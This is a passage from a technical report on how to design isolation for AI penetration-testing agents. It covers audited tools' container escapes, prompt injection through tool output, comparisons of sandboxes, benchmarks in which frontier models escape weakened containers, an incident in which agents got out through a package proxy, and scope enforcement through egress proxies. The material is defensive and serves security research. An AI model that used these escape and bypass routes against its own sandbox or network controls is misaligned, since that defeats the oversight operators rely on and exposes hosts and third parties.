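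Another shortcut is to let the worker start its own containers. Docker, the program that runs the containers, receives commands through a connection called the Docker socket, and anyone who can use it can take over the host. DarkMoon and PentAGI both passed the socket to the container that ran the agent's commands. AkitaOnRails' *AI-Jail* (2026) describes the same mistake in a general-purpose sandbox for AI agents, which automatically shared the socket with the sandboxed agent whenever it found one. A user reported the problem in July 2026, and the maintainer released a version the same day that shares the socket only if the user asks.

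The orchestrator can run in its own container or directly on the host. Pasquini and colleagues found no fundamental need for the container, but they include one in the layout as a second barrier in case an attacker gets past the first.

vxcontrol's *PentAGI* offers a stronger version of this separation and strongly recommends running the workers on a separate server in production. In its installation guide, *Distributed setup*, the main server sends its orders over an encrypted connection protected by certificates. An attacker who takes over a worker is then on a machine that doesn't hold the main server's records or provider keys. This setup requires a second machine and a long manual installation.

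The two-server arrangement covers only part of the reference layout. Its workers can use a second copy of Docker that runs with full system rights on their server, so an attacker might take over the whole worker server. The guide also doesn't include a proxy to limit where the workers can connect. It describes the arrangement as an advanced setup, while the standard installation puts everything on one machine. The auditors found the exposed socket in the standard installation, although the project advertises "complete isolation".

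Separate containers don't help much if they share a network. An orchestrator's parts usually exchange requests through internal interfaces. Developers often leave these without a password because outsiders can't reach them, but a worker on the same network can. The layout therefore puts the worker and the orchestrator on different networks and opens only the ports they need to exchange commands and results. The front end must also authenticate with a secret that the worker doesn't have, so a mistake in the network settings alone won't let an attacker in. If the orchestrator runs directly on the host, network separation is mandatory.

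AIRecon lacked both protections. Its worker shared the host's network, which makes low-level scanning easier, and its orchestrator accepted requests from that network without authentication. An attacker in the worker could send the orchestrator commands as if they came from the user, and could use one of its tools to run code on the host without breaking out of the container.

RedAmon ran the worker and the orchestrator in separate containers, but they shared an internal network. A service on that network could start scanning containers on the host and accepted requests without authentication. Its only access rule was enforced by web browsers, so an attacker could bypass it by using a program that wasn't a browser. The service also let the caller influence what it started, which gave the attacker access to the host's network. Pasquini and Bazyli use this case to warn about privileged workers,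 since a special-purpose interface protects the operator only if it checks both the caller and the request.

Shared folders give an attacker who controls the worker a slower route to the orchestrator. A folder that both sides can write to is the easiest way to get reports from the worker to the operator, but it becomes dangerous when it also contains code or settings that the orchestrator will load later. The attacker can change one of those files, and the change takes effect the next time the operator starts the tool.

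This happened in three of the audited tools, each time for an understandable reason:

- PentestGPT stored its settings and sign-in details in a folder that survives restarts, and the worker could rewrite the settings.
- PentestAgent shared a configuration folder from the operator's home directory, and a program on the host used that configuration to decide what to launch.
- RedAmon shared the source code of its tool servers with the worker.

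According to RedAmon's developer instructions, the benefit is that a developer who edits one of these files only has to restart the container, not rebuild it. Altering the file did not give the attacker more rights, because RedAmon runs that code only in the worker. But the altered file was on the host's disk, so it remained after the operator replaced the worker.

Read-only access would have blocked the tampering in all three cases. Pasquini and colleagues prefer to avoid shared folders, because a single misplaced file can undo the protection. They also point out that an attacker who can write to the operator's report folder can leave a malicious script there, labelled as proof of a vulnerability, and wait for the operator to run it. The layout replaces the folder with an explicit transfer into an isolated directory, where software or a person can inspect each file.

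### One command and its output

The fourth separation concerns the application interface, because the worker and the orchestrator still need to communicate after the first three. According to Pasquini and colleagues, an agent needs only two channels between them, one for commands and results and one for files. Tracing a single command shows where the first channel can fail.

Suppose the model outputs a command to fetch the front page of a web application within the scope, and the orchestrator passes the command to the worker. The web request leaves through the egress proxy, which checks the destination against the scope policy. The server's reply returns through the proxy, and the worker sends the command's output and error messages to the orchestrator. The orchestrator stores the output, shows it to the operator and adds it to the model's context.

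Sending a command to a worker carries little risk for the orchestrator, since even a malicious command runs only in a worker that the operator already treats as expendable. Receiving the output is more dangerous because it brings untrusted text into the orchestrator, which holds the keys. The target chose the content of the page, and if an attacker already controls the worker, the output may not come from the command at all.

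The worker's output can harm the orchestrator even if the model never reads it. If the orchestrator inserts that output into a database query or a shell command without precautions, part of it can run as an instruction. The same can happen when the orchestrator fills in a page template or rebuilds program objects from stored data. Web developers have dealt with these errors for decades, and the remedies are well known, but an agent's developers may overlook them because they think of the worker as part of their own system.

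Adding the output to the model's context creates a smaller problem. Model providers offer a structured format with a separate field for each tool result, but Strix puts results between its own text markers. Pasquini and colleagues found that hostile output could get outside the marked region and reach the model as though the user had written it. They consider this a minor flaw because it doesn't run any code by itself, though it makes the model easier to manipulate. The provider's format prevents this kind of forgery, but text in the correct field can still manipulate the model.

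For the same reason, the orchestrator should run almost no tools itself. The model chooses which tools to call and with what inputs, and the hostile text it constantly reads can influence those choices. A bad choice exposes only the worker if the tool runs there, but everything the orchestrator can reach if the tool runs in the orchestrator. AIRecon ran its ordinary command tool inside the container but its Python tool on the host, and the Python tool alone was enough for a full escape.

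Even a tool that looks harmless can be misused. Pasquini and colleagues describe one that saves a report under a name the model chooses. Unless the software checks the name, a manipulated model could save the file outside the report folder and overwrite one of the orchestrator's own files. It would be safer to let the orchestrator choose the name.

The orchestrator should stay simple, but this rule can't be absolute because the worker must not hold any keys. A tool that needs a key, such as a paid search service, has to go through the orchestrator, and each such tool adds code to it. Developers can limit the risk by making each of these tools do one fixed thing, but they have to review each one separately.

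Strix follows much of this advice. Its documentation describes a server inside the worker container that executes the agent's tools, so they run on the hostile side of the boundary. This may help explain why Strix did best in the audit, although Pasquini and colleagues don't analyse the reasons. All agents in one Strix scan share the same container, so an attacker who deceives one agent can interfere with the others' work. The container can also make requests to outside systems, which fits the audit's finding that an attacker could use even Strix to attack third parties.

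### Whether the maintainers have fixed the flaws

The audit doesn't mention whether the researchers warned the maintainers or whether anyone has fixed the flaws. Public records on PentAGI suggest slow progress. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-14784* (2026), a notice from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, describes a sandbox flaw in the part of PentAGI that communicates with Docker. The flaw affects versions up to 2.1.0, and in July 2026 the maintainers had yet to accept a proposed fix. Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-14784* (2026) credits the discovery to someone outside the audit team. The description is too brief to tell whether the auditors found the same flaw.

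A separate sandbox flaw in PentAGI became public in August. OffSeq's *CVE-2026-18593* (2026) lists no fixed version as of 1 November and reports that the maintainers never responded to the disclosure. Both flaws are rated medium severity, and the August flaw is hard to exploit.

None of these records shows whether the other eleven tools have changed since June. Users of these tools should check the installed version for a shared Docker socket, writable shared folders, access to the host's network, and unauthenticated internal interfaces. These settings account for most of the escapes in the audit, and an operator can find many of the settings in the tool's container configuration without testing any attack.

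### How Rapid7 and AWS describe their systems

Commercial vendors publish more about how they divide the work than about isolation. In *Formalizing Red Teaming Offensive Methodology as a Multi-Agent AI Architecture* (2026), Rapid7, a security company that also sells a continuous testing service, describes a system its own testers use. The system's "orchestrator" tracks the state of the test and assigns enumeration, code review, live testing and reporting to specialist agents, but does no testing itself.

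Rapid7's separate routing resembles the rule that an orchestrator should run almost no tools, but Rapid7 justifies it differently, saying it makes the system more predictable and easier to audit. Dividing the roles protects the operator only if the specialists also run in separate environments, and Rapid7 doesn't describe any isolation of processes, networks or files.

Rapid7 describes strict controls on what its agents may start. The system checks every action against the scope before running it, and it reports systems outside the scope without probing them. It also classifies live tests as non-destructive, destructive or ambiguous, but in the current deployment a human tester approves all of them. This makes the system much less autonomous than the twelve tools in the audit and gives a person a chance to notice a trap. But like the guardrails in the audit, these controls apply before a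 command runs, so by themselves they would not contain a hostile program that the tester had approved by mistake.

To save money, Rapid7 uses fixed scripts instead of a model for routine jobs such as looking up domain names and listing certificates. This may also improve security, because a fixed script gives a manipulated model fewer choices than a command line does, much like the narrow interface of a privileged worker. Rapid7 also says that building the system taught its team what happens when scope limits depend on a model following instructions and no program enforces them.

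AWS gives its specialised agents more freedom. They can run code, send large numbers of unusual inputs to an application and search a database of known flaws, all within time limits. They return structured reports with the type of flaw, the affected address and the evidence. These are easier to check than raw terminal output, though the evidence may still contain text from the target. Trying to reproduce each finding afterwards guards against false findings more than against hostile targets, and it requires contacting the same target again.

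AWS's description omits where the agents' code runs, what it can reach and where the system keeps customers' login credentials. The isolation could be excellent, since AWS has long experience running untrusted code safely, but a customer can't judge it from the published design and would have to ask AWS about each of the four separations.

### A design without a test

Nobody appears to have built the complete reference layout and published measurements of it. Pasquini and colleagues derive it from the failures they found and don't report an implementation. Their reasoning is strong where a separation directly removes an attack route they used. For example, removing the shared folder prevents an attacker from rewriting the orchestrator's settings through it. Only attacking a working system can show whether a full implementation would contain new routes.

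The audited tools provide some indirect evidence. RedAmon had separate containers and still failed through its network and shared folder, so separating the operating environment is not enough. Strix kept its secrets out of the worker's reach and survived the later stages of the attack. But the twelve tools differ in many ways, so comparing them can't show how much each separation contributes.

AgentSandbox comes closest to measuring the effects of this separation. Zhang and colleagues report that it substantially reduced privacy risks while remaining useful for its intended tasks. However, their agents were general assistants and the design mainly protects personal data, so the results do not show how a penetration-testing agent would perform if it had to send every scan through a narrow interface.

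A useful test would run the same agent with and without the layout. It would repeat the audit's attacks and measure how many real flaws the agent still found, how long it took, and how often an operator had to step in. The frequency of operator interventions matters because people tend to switch off protections that get in their way, and nearly every failure in the audit began with something done for convenience.

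With this layout, the operator no longer has to trust the model or the worker, but depends much more on the code that handles the worker's output, the interfaces of the privileged workers, and the proxy. Pasquini and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantees depend on correct implementation. Small programs with one job are easier to check than a language model, but each development team will probably write its own. A single mistake in one can let an attacker get past the container, as RedAmon's scanning service shows.

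## Sandboxes and operating-system privileges

Once a hostile file is running in the worker, only the sandbox keeps it away from the operator's machine. Nine of the twelve tools that Pasquini and colleagues audited can use Docker containers for this. Containers are lightweight and familiar, but they depend on the host's kernel to enforce the separation. Penetration testing also tends to require system privileges that weaken this separation.

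### What a container isolates and what it shares

A Linux program can't reach the disk or the network by itself. It makes a system call to the kernel, and the processor switches to a more privileged mode while the kernel does the work. Containers rely on two kernel features, as Bhardwaj (2026) explains in *From fork() to Fleet*, a talk on running untrusted code at OpenAI. Namespaces give a group of processes its own view of the running programs, the files and the network. Control groups limit how much processor time and memory the group can use.

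Containers give processes a private view of the system, but those processes still send their system calls to the host's kernel. An attacker who exploits a flaw in that kernel can take over the host.

Linux can reduce this risk with a filter that blocks chosen system calls. Bhardwaj objects that nobody knows in advance which calls an agent will need, so a strict filter keeps breaking legitimate work. The problem is worse for penetration testers, whose tools often use unusual parts of the kernel.

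On a Mac or Windows computer, Docker runs containers inside a Linux virtual machine, so a program that escapes its container reaches the virtual machine before the host. This helps, but the virtual machine often has access to the user's folders.

### Stronger boundaries and their costs

| Sandbox | What separates the worker from the host | Main cost | What an attacker can still exploit |
|---|---|---|---|
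| Container | Restrictions enforced by the host's kernel | Very little | One kernel flaw, one flaw in the container software or one careless setting |
| User-space kernel | A program that handles most system calls itself | Slower connections and file access | A flaw in that program, followed by one in the host's kernel |
| MicroVM | A separate kernel and the processor's virtualisation features | Slower switching, less flexible memory, limited graphics hardware | A flaw in the virtualisation software or its virtual devices |
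| Capability-based microkernel | A very small kernel that refuses anything not explicitly granted | Most existing software needs adapting | Functions the worker legitimately holds, and flaws in trusted code outside the kernel |

Google's gVisor is the best-known user-space kernel. It runs as an ordinary program that handles most of the sandboxed program's system calls, with a companion process for files. An attacker who breaks into gVisor controls only that ordinary program and needs a second flaw to reach the host's kernel. Bhardwaj warns that current models may be able to find and combine such flaws.

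*Caging the Agents* (2026), which describes a healthcare deployment, reports that gVisor's overhead is about 2 to 5 milliseconds per new connection and 20 to 40% on sequential file reads. The delay hardly mattered there because the agents spent most of their time waiting for a model to reply. A port scan makes far more connections, and checking all 65,535 TCP ports on one machine in sequence would take about two to five and a half minutes longer. The added delay would probably be shorter in practice because scanners check many ports at once.

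A microVM gives the worker its own Linux kernel. The processor keeps this "guest" kernel separate from the host's, so an attacker who fully controls the guest still has not reached the host. It is called "micro" because the host program that runs the virtual machine supports few devices and starts quickly. Amazon runs customers' code this way in Lambda and Fargate, according to *SideKernel* (2026), which presents a microVM sandbox for coding agents on Macs.

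The attacker's remaining way out is through the virtualisation software and the virtual disks and network cards it provides. Bhardwaj says that newer versions of this software use Rust, a programming language that prevents many memory errors, and confine each virtual device separately. He considers escaping much harder than from a container, but says escapes have happened and expects more.

He also describes the drawbacks, though without figures. Switching between guest and host takes time, and the host can't quickly reclaim memory that a guest no longer uses. Several microVMs can't easily share direct access to one graphics processor, which may matter to testers who use one to crack passwords.

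A stronger boundary around the worker doesn't protect the services that the worker is allowed to contact. The technology news site The Stack reports that in OpenAI's July incident, the agents got out through a package proxy that the company had deliberately let them use.

*Airlock* (Abdollahi, Al Sadi and colleagues, 2026) argues that even ordinary virtual machines are not enough, because agents have already escaped from some. Its design places the agent in one virtual machine and the software that checks its file and network requests in another. The processor protects each machine from the other and from the host, so an attacker who takes over the agent's kernel still can't change the rules for those requests. On a development board that approximates the intended hardware, data throughput between the machines fell by 51 to 70% compared with running the agent and the checking software in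 one machine. Most file operations lost less than 15%.

Airlock is a research prototype for a security feature of Arm processors, and versions for Intel and AMD don't exist yet. It would also need changes for penetration testing. The agent's machine has no network card of its own, only a channel to the checking software, so a scanner that builds its own packets probably wouldn't work.

The ranking of these sandboxes is based mostly on how many barriers an attacker must break. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (Rashidi, 2026) reviewed 39 papers and found that researchers almost never compare isolation designs on a shared benchmark.

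### How often frontier models escape from containers

Researchers at the UK's AISI and the University of Oxford tested whether models could escape from containers with known weaknesses (Marchand, O Cathain and colleagues, 2026, *Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape*). They told the models to escape and checked whether the models could read a file on the surrounding virtual machine. Each of the 18 tasks had one deliberate weakness. Four weaknesses were in the software that manages groups of containers, eight were in the container software or its settings, and six were in the kernel or in how the container used it.

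Each model made five attempts at each task. In the first round, these were some of the overall success rates:

- GPT-5: 50%
- Claude Opus 4.5: 49%
- GPT-5.2: 27%
- Claude Haiku 4.5: 18%
- GPT-OSS-120B: 16%

The larger models usually succeeded on the easier tasks, which mostly involved careless settings. On tasks of medium difficulty, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 each succeeded 40% of the time, and neither solved any of the hardest ones. Many attempts cost only about a dollar. GPT-5.2's lower score may partly reflect reluctance, since it stopped trying in 92% of its failed runs.

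These results were out of date within two months. Marchand and colleagues tested newer models with up to 100 million tokens per attempt, forty times the original limit, and Claude Mythos Preview escaped at least once in every task. It made five attempts at each of 18 tasks and failed in only 14 runs, a success rate of about 84%. The sandbox had crashed in all 14 failed runs. The larger budget makes it hard to say how much of the improvement came from the model. The paper also gives two different baseline scores for Claude Opus 4.5, 49% in one place and 56% in another.

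The benchmark doesn't show how often a model would escape from a patched and carefully configured container. The researchers planted every weakness, chose flaws with known exploits, and had nobody watching for attacks. They also excluded escapes from virtual machines, so the benchmark gives no comparable rate for microVMs.

Still, the models found four unintended routes, including default login details on the surrounding virtual machine. The researchers had to close these before they could use the benchmark, even though they had designed the environment to contain escapes. An operator who sets up a penetration-testing tool in an afternoon is likely to leave more openings.

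Marchand and colleagues advise developers to treat plain Docker isolation as insufficient. They cite the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, which recommends a virtual machine as the minimum, with a container inside it to remove unnecessary rights.

### Shared kernels and patching

A kernel flaw called Copy Fail showed in 2026 how little time an operator may have to patch. It lets an ordinary user become administrator on most versions of Linux released since 2017. According to UCLA's *Linux Kernel Local Privilege Escalation Vulnerability (Copy Fail)*, the kernel's security team received a report on 23 March, and developers committed a fix on 1 April. The flaw became public on 29 April, and a working exploit appeared within 24 hours.

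The University of Toronto's *“Copy Fail” Linux kernel LPE and container escape* (2026) describes the flaw as a way to escape containers and tells administrators to update container hosts as soon as possible. Schneier on Security's *Copy.Fail Linux Vulnerability* lists AI agents with shell access in containers among the systems at risk, and says blocking the flaw with a system-call filter requires a custom filter.

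The flaw was in the host's kernel, so the operator has to install the new kernel on the host and normally restart the host. Updating the worker's container image would not have helped, because the image does not include the host's kernel. Resetting the worker after each test would not have helped either, because the next worker would run on the same kernel.

Security company Bugcrowd lists gVisor and Firecracker, the microVM software that Amazon uses, as unaffected because their sandboxes don't share the host's kernel. This slightly simplifies how gVisor works, since it runs on the host's kernel but prevents the sandboxed program from calling it directly. In both cases, the extra layer gives the operator more time to patch, but it also needs patches of its own.

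Operators may need that time more often. The researcher who found Copy Fail used AI-assisted analysis, and Bugcrowd reports that the scan took about an hour. UW–Madison's *Linux Kernel Privilege Escalation to Root Vulnerabilities Tracker* lists Copy Fail as actively exploited and includes several similar flaws from 2026, some with public exploit code. For a container-based worker, it makes sense to check for kernel updates before every test and postpone the test if a known escape has no fix.

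### Why penetration testing strains isolation

Nmap builds its own network packets for tasks such as identifying a machine's operating system from its replies to unusual packets. This requires permission to use raw sockets, and Nmap usually runs as administrator inside the container.

Developers often respond by giving these rights to the whole worker. In every containerised tool in the audit, the worker's processes ran as administrator. Pasquini and colleagues also list extra rights for eight tools, including these:

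| Extra right | What it allows | Tools that granted it |
|---|---|---|
| Network administration | Changing network interfaces, routes and firewall rules | CAI, PentestAgent, PentestGPT, RedAmon, Strix, DarkMoon, AIRecon |
| Raw sockets | Building and reading network packets directly | CAI, RedAmon, Strix, DarkMoon, AIRecon |
| The host's network | Reaching services meant only for the host | CAI, DarkMoon, AIRecon |
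| Fully privileged mode | Nearly all administrator rights, with most container protections off | CAI, PentestAgent |
| Control of Docker | Starting new containers with any rights | CAI (development setup), PentAGI, DarkMoon |

Some of CAI's and PentAGI's rights applied only to the container that held the orchestrator. RedAmon and CAI also switched off the system-call filter.

These rights differ greatly in risk. Strix granted raw sockets and network administration, yet the auditors found no reliable escape from it. But fully privileged mode and control of Docker remove most of the isolation. Marchand and colleagues gave both their lowest difficulty rating and estimated that a specialist could escape in less than ten minutes. Several audited tools therefore started with a weakness that frontier models already exploit reliably.

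Docker's standard settings have long given containers raw-socket access, though Pasquini and colleagues write that containers lack it by default. An operator who wants a tightly restricted worker may therefore have to remove the right explicitly, rather than just leave it out of the tool's configuration.

A microVM would reduce the conflict between scanning and isolation. An agent with administrator rights in a microVM has those rights over the guest's kernel, so it can build packets without gaining the same rights over the host's kernel. The operator would still have to control where those packets go. Operators who stay with containers can instead use the privileged workers from Pasquini and colleagues' layout.

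### A port scanner in a privileged worker

The privileged Nmap worker can use raw sockets, and the model can use the worker only by sending it requests through a small interface. Pasquini and colleagues say only that these requests may set "common parameters and flags".

A cautious version of the interface could look like this:

| What the model may set | How the interface checks it |
|---|---|
| Target | It must be a valid address or name within the scope |
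| Ports | They must be whole numbers from 1 to 65,535, up to a set quantity |
| Scan type | The model picks from a short list |
| Operating-system detection | On or off |
| Speed | The model picks a preset, up to the operator's maximum |

The interface rejects any request that contains anything else. If it accepts the request, it builds the Nmap command itself, passing each value as a separate argument. It should never paste the model's text into a shell command, because the shell might interpret part of that text as another command.

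A hostname can resolve to a different address after the interface has checked it. Rashidi describes a class of such flaws, in which something changes between a check and the action that relies on it. The interface can avoid the problem by resolving the name once, checking the resulting address against the scope and giving Nmap that address instead of the name.

A list of permitted options is much safer than a list of forbidden ones. Rashidi cites a test of 1,709 lists of forbidden commands from public code. Between 69.0% and 98.6% of them had gaps, depending on the kind of bypass. A list of permitted options can also be wrong, but if its author forgets an option, the tool only loses a feature.

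The interface should leave out Nmap's scripting option, which would let the model run its own code with the extra rights. It should also leave out options that read or write files the model chooses, since these could load unexpected data or overwrite part of the worker.

This design sacrifices some functionality, although Pasquini and colleagues say that it limits abuse "without sacrificing functionality". A few Nmap scripts need raw packets, so neither the ordinary worker nor the privileged one could run them. The agent also couldn't write its own packet-building program for an unusual protocol and run it with the necessary rights. An operator could restore some of this functionality by installing a fixed set of reviewed scripts that the model can select by name. Each script would add code to review, and its inputs would need the same checks as Nmap's.

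Much routine work would remain possible. A program can find open TCP ports without special rights by trying to connect to each one normally. Pasquini and colleagues say that the vast majority of tools work without special rights, though they give no count. Every other tool that needs such rights would require its own container and interface, or a carefully reviewed place in an existing one.

The target can still attack the privileged worker. Nmap parses replies that the target controls, and a flaw in the parsing code could let a hostile server take over the container without using the interface. The egress proxy and the ban on secrets should therefore cover the privileged worker too.

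### Measuring the effect of fewer functions

Nobody has published a test of this port-scanner design, but *Taming AI Agents with seL4* (Alhindi, 2026) describes a November 2026 experiment that measured the effect of a similar restriction on other agents. The agents ran on seL4, a microkernel of about 10,000 lines of code. A microkernel does only the most basic operating-system jobs and leaves the rest to separate programs.

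In the seL4 kernel, a program can reach an object only if it holds a "capability" for it, which is an unforgeable reference to the object together with permission to use it in certain ways. seL4's developers have used proof-checking software to show that the kernel enforces these limits in certain configurations.

Alhindi tested the design on the banking and workplace-chat tasks from AgentDojo, the prompt-injection benchmark that CaMeL's developers also used. None of these tasks is a penetration test. The model was GPT-4o mini, which is small and old by late-2026 standards. Alhindi ran each of the 249 combinations of a task and an attack three times, for 747 cases.

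The agent held capabilities for every function in one version and only for those the user's task needed in the other. The model was given the full list of functions in both versions, so a deceived model could still try to call a function for which the agent held no capability.

| Result | All functions | Only the functions needed |
|---|---|---|
| Successful attacks | 358 of 747 (48%) | 52 of 747 (7%) |
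| Tasks completed under attack | 46% | 43% |
| Tasks completed without an attack | 68% | 58% |

The improvement came from removing functions. Moving the agent to seL4 without removing any made little difference, since 52% of attacks succeeded with the standard software and 48% with seL4. The kernel made the limit hard to bypass, refusing all 2,095 attempts to call functions the agent didn't have access to.

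The restriction also seems to have kept the model from completing some tasks. Neither drop in completed tasks was statistically significant, but the comparison without attacks used only 37 tasks, so a real loss of ten percentage points could easily have gone undetected. Some tasks may have failed because the model tried to call a function it didn't need and the kernel blocked the call.

All 52 remaining attacks used functions that the task required. About half used the payment function, which the agent needed to pay a bill but could also use to pay the attacker. A capability for that function doesn't specify who may receive the money, so preventing these payments would require a further check on the recipient, much as the port-scanner interface has to check the target's address.

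The 7% also depends on how consistently the model followed the attacker. In another experiment, Alhindi replaced the model with a script that made every call the attack needed. The script succeeded in 248 of 249 cases with all functions available, and in 67 (27%) with only the necessary ones. The 27% figure is more relevant to a design that assumes a malicious model, as Pasquini and colleagues' does.

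Both figures are probably lower than a real operator would achieve. Alhindi took the list of necessary functions from the benchmark's solutions, but an operator has to choose them before knowing how the task will go. The prototype also ran on emulated hardware in a configuration that seL4's proofs don't cover, and Alhindi didn't measure its speed.

A smaller experiment supports returning scan results in a fixed format. Alhindi built a team of agents to process invoices and sent it an email with a planted instruction to change a supplier's bank account. The instruction reached the coordinating agent in 23 of 40 runs, and the agent changed the account in 7. Alhindi then replaced the agent that read the emails with a simple program that extracted only fields such as the invoice number and the total. In another 40 runs, the instruction never reached the coordinating agent. A privileged worker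 could return only port numbers and their status, though an agent looking for known flaws would also need the service names and versions, which the target can falsify.

The main result applies less well to the ordinary worker. AgentDojo divides an agent's work into separate functions, such as reading a file or sending a payment, so Alhindi could remove the ones a task didn't need. A penetration-testing agent does most of its work through a single function that runs shell commands. Most tests can't continue without that function, and it lets the agent do almost anything the sandbox and the network permit.

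## Network limits and the authorised scope of a test

A hostile program can attack other people over the network without leaving its container. The egress proxy is meant to stop such attacks, but it needs exact rules, and the scope of a test starts as an agreement between people.

### From a written agreement to a set of rules

Practitioners wrote the Penetration Testing Execution Standard as a guide for their own profession. According to *PTES-PRE-1*, The Art of Service's summary of the standard's rules on scope, the tester and client must define which address ranges, domains, applications, physical sites and business units the test includes or excludes.

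Agreements also limit how a test is conducted. *Rules of Engagement (RoE) for Continuous Internal Security Testing*, from the security company Praetorian, forbids brute-force password guessing, denial-of-service attacks and unvetted tools. Some riskier steps, such as removing security software from a machine, need approval from an authorised person at the client.

Suppose an online shop orders a test of its website, which runs on a cloud address that the shop shares with other companies. The agreement could become these rules:

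| What the owner agreed to | Rule | What enforces it |
|---|---|---|
| A test of the shop's main domain | That exact name, without subdomains | Egress proxy |
| Use of the shared cloud address | Connections to that address only if they are for the shop's domain | Egress proxy |
| A test of the website only | Ports 80 and 443, the standard web ports | Egress proxy |
| Testing at night | 8 p.m. to 6 a.m. in the shop's time zone | Egress proxy |
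| No disruption | A limit on requests per second | Egress proxy, but only partly |
| No real orders | An instruction to the agent, and a person's approval for checkout steps | Model, orchestrator and operator |

The last two terms are harder to enforce because they concern the effects of requests. A single request can crash a fragile server, however low the limit, and submitting an order looks much like submitting any other web form.

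Some tools store such rules in a file that both people and programs can read. ROE Gate, a project that checks agents' actions, uses one to record the scope, schedule, allowed and denied actions, data handling and emergency procedures. Someone still has to compare the file with the signed agreement, since one mistyped digit in an address can put a stranger's system in scope.

Praetorian's document puts all of the client's assets in scope by default, except those the client lists as exclusions. This helps testers find forgotten machines, but it leaves any fragile system the client forgets to exclude open to attack. For an autonomous agent, it is safer to list what is permitted and block everything else. An operator who needs a broad internal test can list the client's own address ranges and then subtract the exclusions.

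The reference layout keeps these rules where only the operator can change them. The *Autonomous Penetration Testing Standard* (2026) from OWASP, a non-profit foundation best known for its web security guides, also requires "immutable" scope enforcement. *Who Watches the Robot Hacker?* (2026) objects that an immutable scope conflicts with agents meant to discover new targets. The standard does recommend scope adjustment and target discovery for its highest tier.

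The two aims are compatible, because the agent can report a new server and the operator can add it to the rules after confirming who owns it. However, waiting for approval delays the test. Praetorian gives its clients two business days to answer a request for approval, which is a long time for an agent that can break through a whole network overnight.

### One permitted domain, a redirect and a shared address

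Here is how the proxy might handle five connections during the shop's test:

| Connection from the worker | Decision |
|---|---|
| To the shop's domain on a web port | Allow |
| To another company's sign-in service, after a redirect from the shop | Block, or allow only for signing in |
| To the shared cloud address, but for another customer's website | Block |
| To the shared cloud address on the port for remote login | Block |
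| To the shop's domain after its address has changed | Hold until the operator confirms the new address |

A redirect is a reply that sends the browser to a different address. The proxy should return it to the worker and check the next request separately. If the proxy followed the redirect itself, the permission for the shop would carry over to a company that never agreed to a test.

Blocking the sign-in service completely would limit the test to pages that need no account. XBOW, which sells automated penetration tests, describes a compromise in *Scope configuration*. Customers can mark domains as "Attackable" or "Allow Visit", and the system blocks all others at the network level. XBOW drafts the initial list from the domains it contacts during sign-in and asks the customer to review it. The company warns that incorrect scope is a common cause of failed or incomplete tests.

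Network rules can't fully distinguish visiting a site from attacking it, because a normal sign-in and a guess at a stranger's password are the same kind of request. An operator can reduce the risk by permitting only the sign-in pages, at a low request rate, or by having a fixed program sign in before the agent starts.

The shared cloud address needs a rule that checks both the address and the site name. Many customers' websites can use one address, and the cloud company's server picks the site by the name in the request. Permitting the address alone would expose all of those sites to the test. A port scan doesn't include a site name, so scanning this address would test the cloud company's equipment. The operator has to skip the scan or get the cloud company's permission.

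### Checking commands and controlling traffic

Many tools enforce the scope by checking the actions the model proposes. For example, CodeWall's *Guardrails* describes a commercial product that validates every action against the scope before executing it. RedAmon, one of the tools that Pasquini and colleagues audited, comes with a list of about 150 sensitive domains, including government sites and banks. It compares the target with this list when the user creates an operation, and a second model later reviews each tool call.

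Such a check fails when the harmful action never appears in a proposal. Suppose the model proposes running a program that it downloaded from the permitted server. The command contains no outside address, so the check approves it. The program then connects to a hospital's network directly from the worker, so there is no second proposal to check.

All seven audited tools with guardrails had this weakness. Pasquini and colleagues add that the operator would probably not notice the attack without reading the worker's raw system logs, because nothing about it reaches the orchestrator or the user interface.

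An egress proxy handles the same case differently. The gateway drops the program's connection because the hospital's address is not on the list.

The gateway has to be outside the worker. Pasquini and colleagues call for enforcement in the worker's operating environment, below the level of tool calls, but they place the network filter in an external proxy. An external proxy is safer for these tools because their workers run as administrator and many can change their own firewall rules.

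ROE Gate checks each proposed action against fixed rules for schedule, scope and forbidden actions, in a set order, and sends unclear cases to a separate model. Each approved action gets a token that works once, expires after 30 seconds and is signed so that the agent can't forge it. However, the token restricts only tools that require one, and an ordinary network connection doesn't require one.

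ROE Gate also describes its judging model as immune to prompt injection from the agent because the model receives only the action and the policy. That claim is too strong, because the agent writes the action and a hostile target can influence what the agent writes.

Checking proposals is still useful because a person or program can often tell from a command whether it will read a customer record or delete it, while a proxy may be unable to tell from the request. The checker can also explain a rejection, so the agent can change its plan instead of retrying a blocked connection. Pasquini and colleagues see little security benefit in detailed command rules because the worker is disposable, but that reasoning doesn't cover damage to the target's database.

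### How a connection passes through the proxy

Pasquini and colleagues say little about how the proxy works, except that it blocks domains that are not on an allowlist or are on a blocklist. Anyone implementing it has to decide several other details.

First, the worker must have no way out except through the gateway. Putting the proxy's address in the worker's settings isn't enough, because a program can ignore those settings. The network itself has to send all traffic to the gateway, including IPv6 traffic, which administrators sometimes forget to filter.

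A connection usually begins with the Domain Name System (DNS) translating a domain name into a numerical address. The target's owner controls which address is returned. GitLab's *DNS rebinding* describes an attack in which a malicious host uses this control to redirect a request to another address. In a penetration test, the permitted name could then lead to a third party or to a machine on the operator's network.

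The proxy can prevent this as the port-scanner interface does, by connecting only to the address it has checked. It should reject private addresses, which organisations use inside their own networks, unless the operator has listed them for an internal test. It should also refuse to look up names outside the scope, since even a lookup sends text from the worker to an outside server.

Cloud services complicate network limits because their addresses change often. Asking the operator about every change would interrupt the test, but accepting every new address would remove the protection. A reasonable compromise is to accept changes within a range the operator has approved in advance, provided the connection is still for the permitted domain.

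Most web traffic is encrypted. Without decrypting it, the proxy can read the destination IP address and usually the site name that the client announces when it opens the connection, but not the page address, form contents or the site name inside the encrypted request. The visible details would normally be enough if the shop had its own IP address, but on the shared address they don't confirm which customer's site the request is for.

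To check the encrypted part, the operator can set the worker to trust a certificate that belongs to the proxy. The proxy then decrypts each request, compares it with the rules, encrypts it again and sends it on. This has several costs:

- The proxy handles passwords and customer data in readable form, so it becomes more valuable to an attacker.
- It has to process more hostile content, which gives an attacker more code to exploit.
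- Some programs reject the proxy's certificate and stop working.
- Tests of the target's own encryption give misleading results, because the worker is connected to the proxy.

Penetration testers also use many protocols that a web proxy can't interpret, for example to test databases, mail servers and remote logins. For this traffic, the gateway has to act as a firewall that compares each packet's address, protocol and port with the rules. It should forward permitted scan packets with as few changes as possible, because Nmap's results depend on small details in the replies. Most of these protocols don't name a website, so the operator should permit them only for addresses that belong to the target alone.

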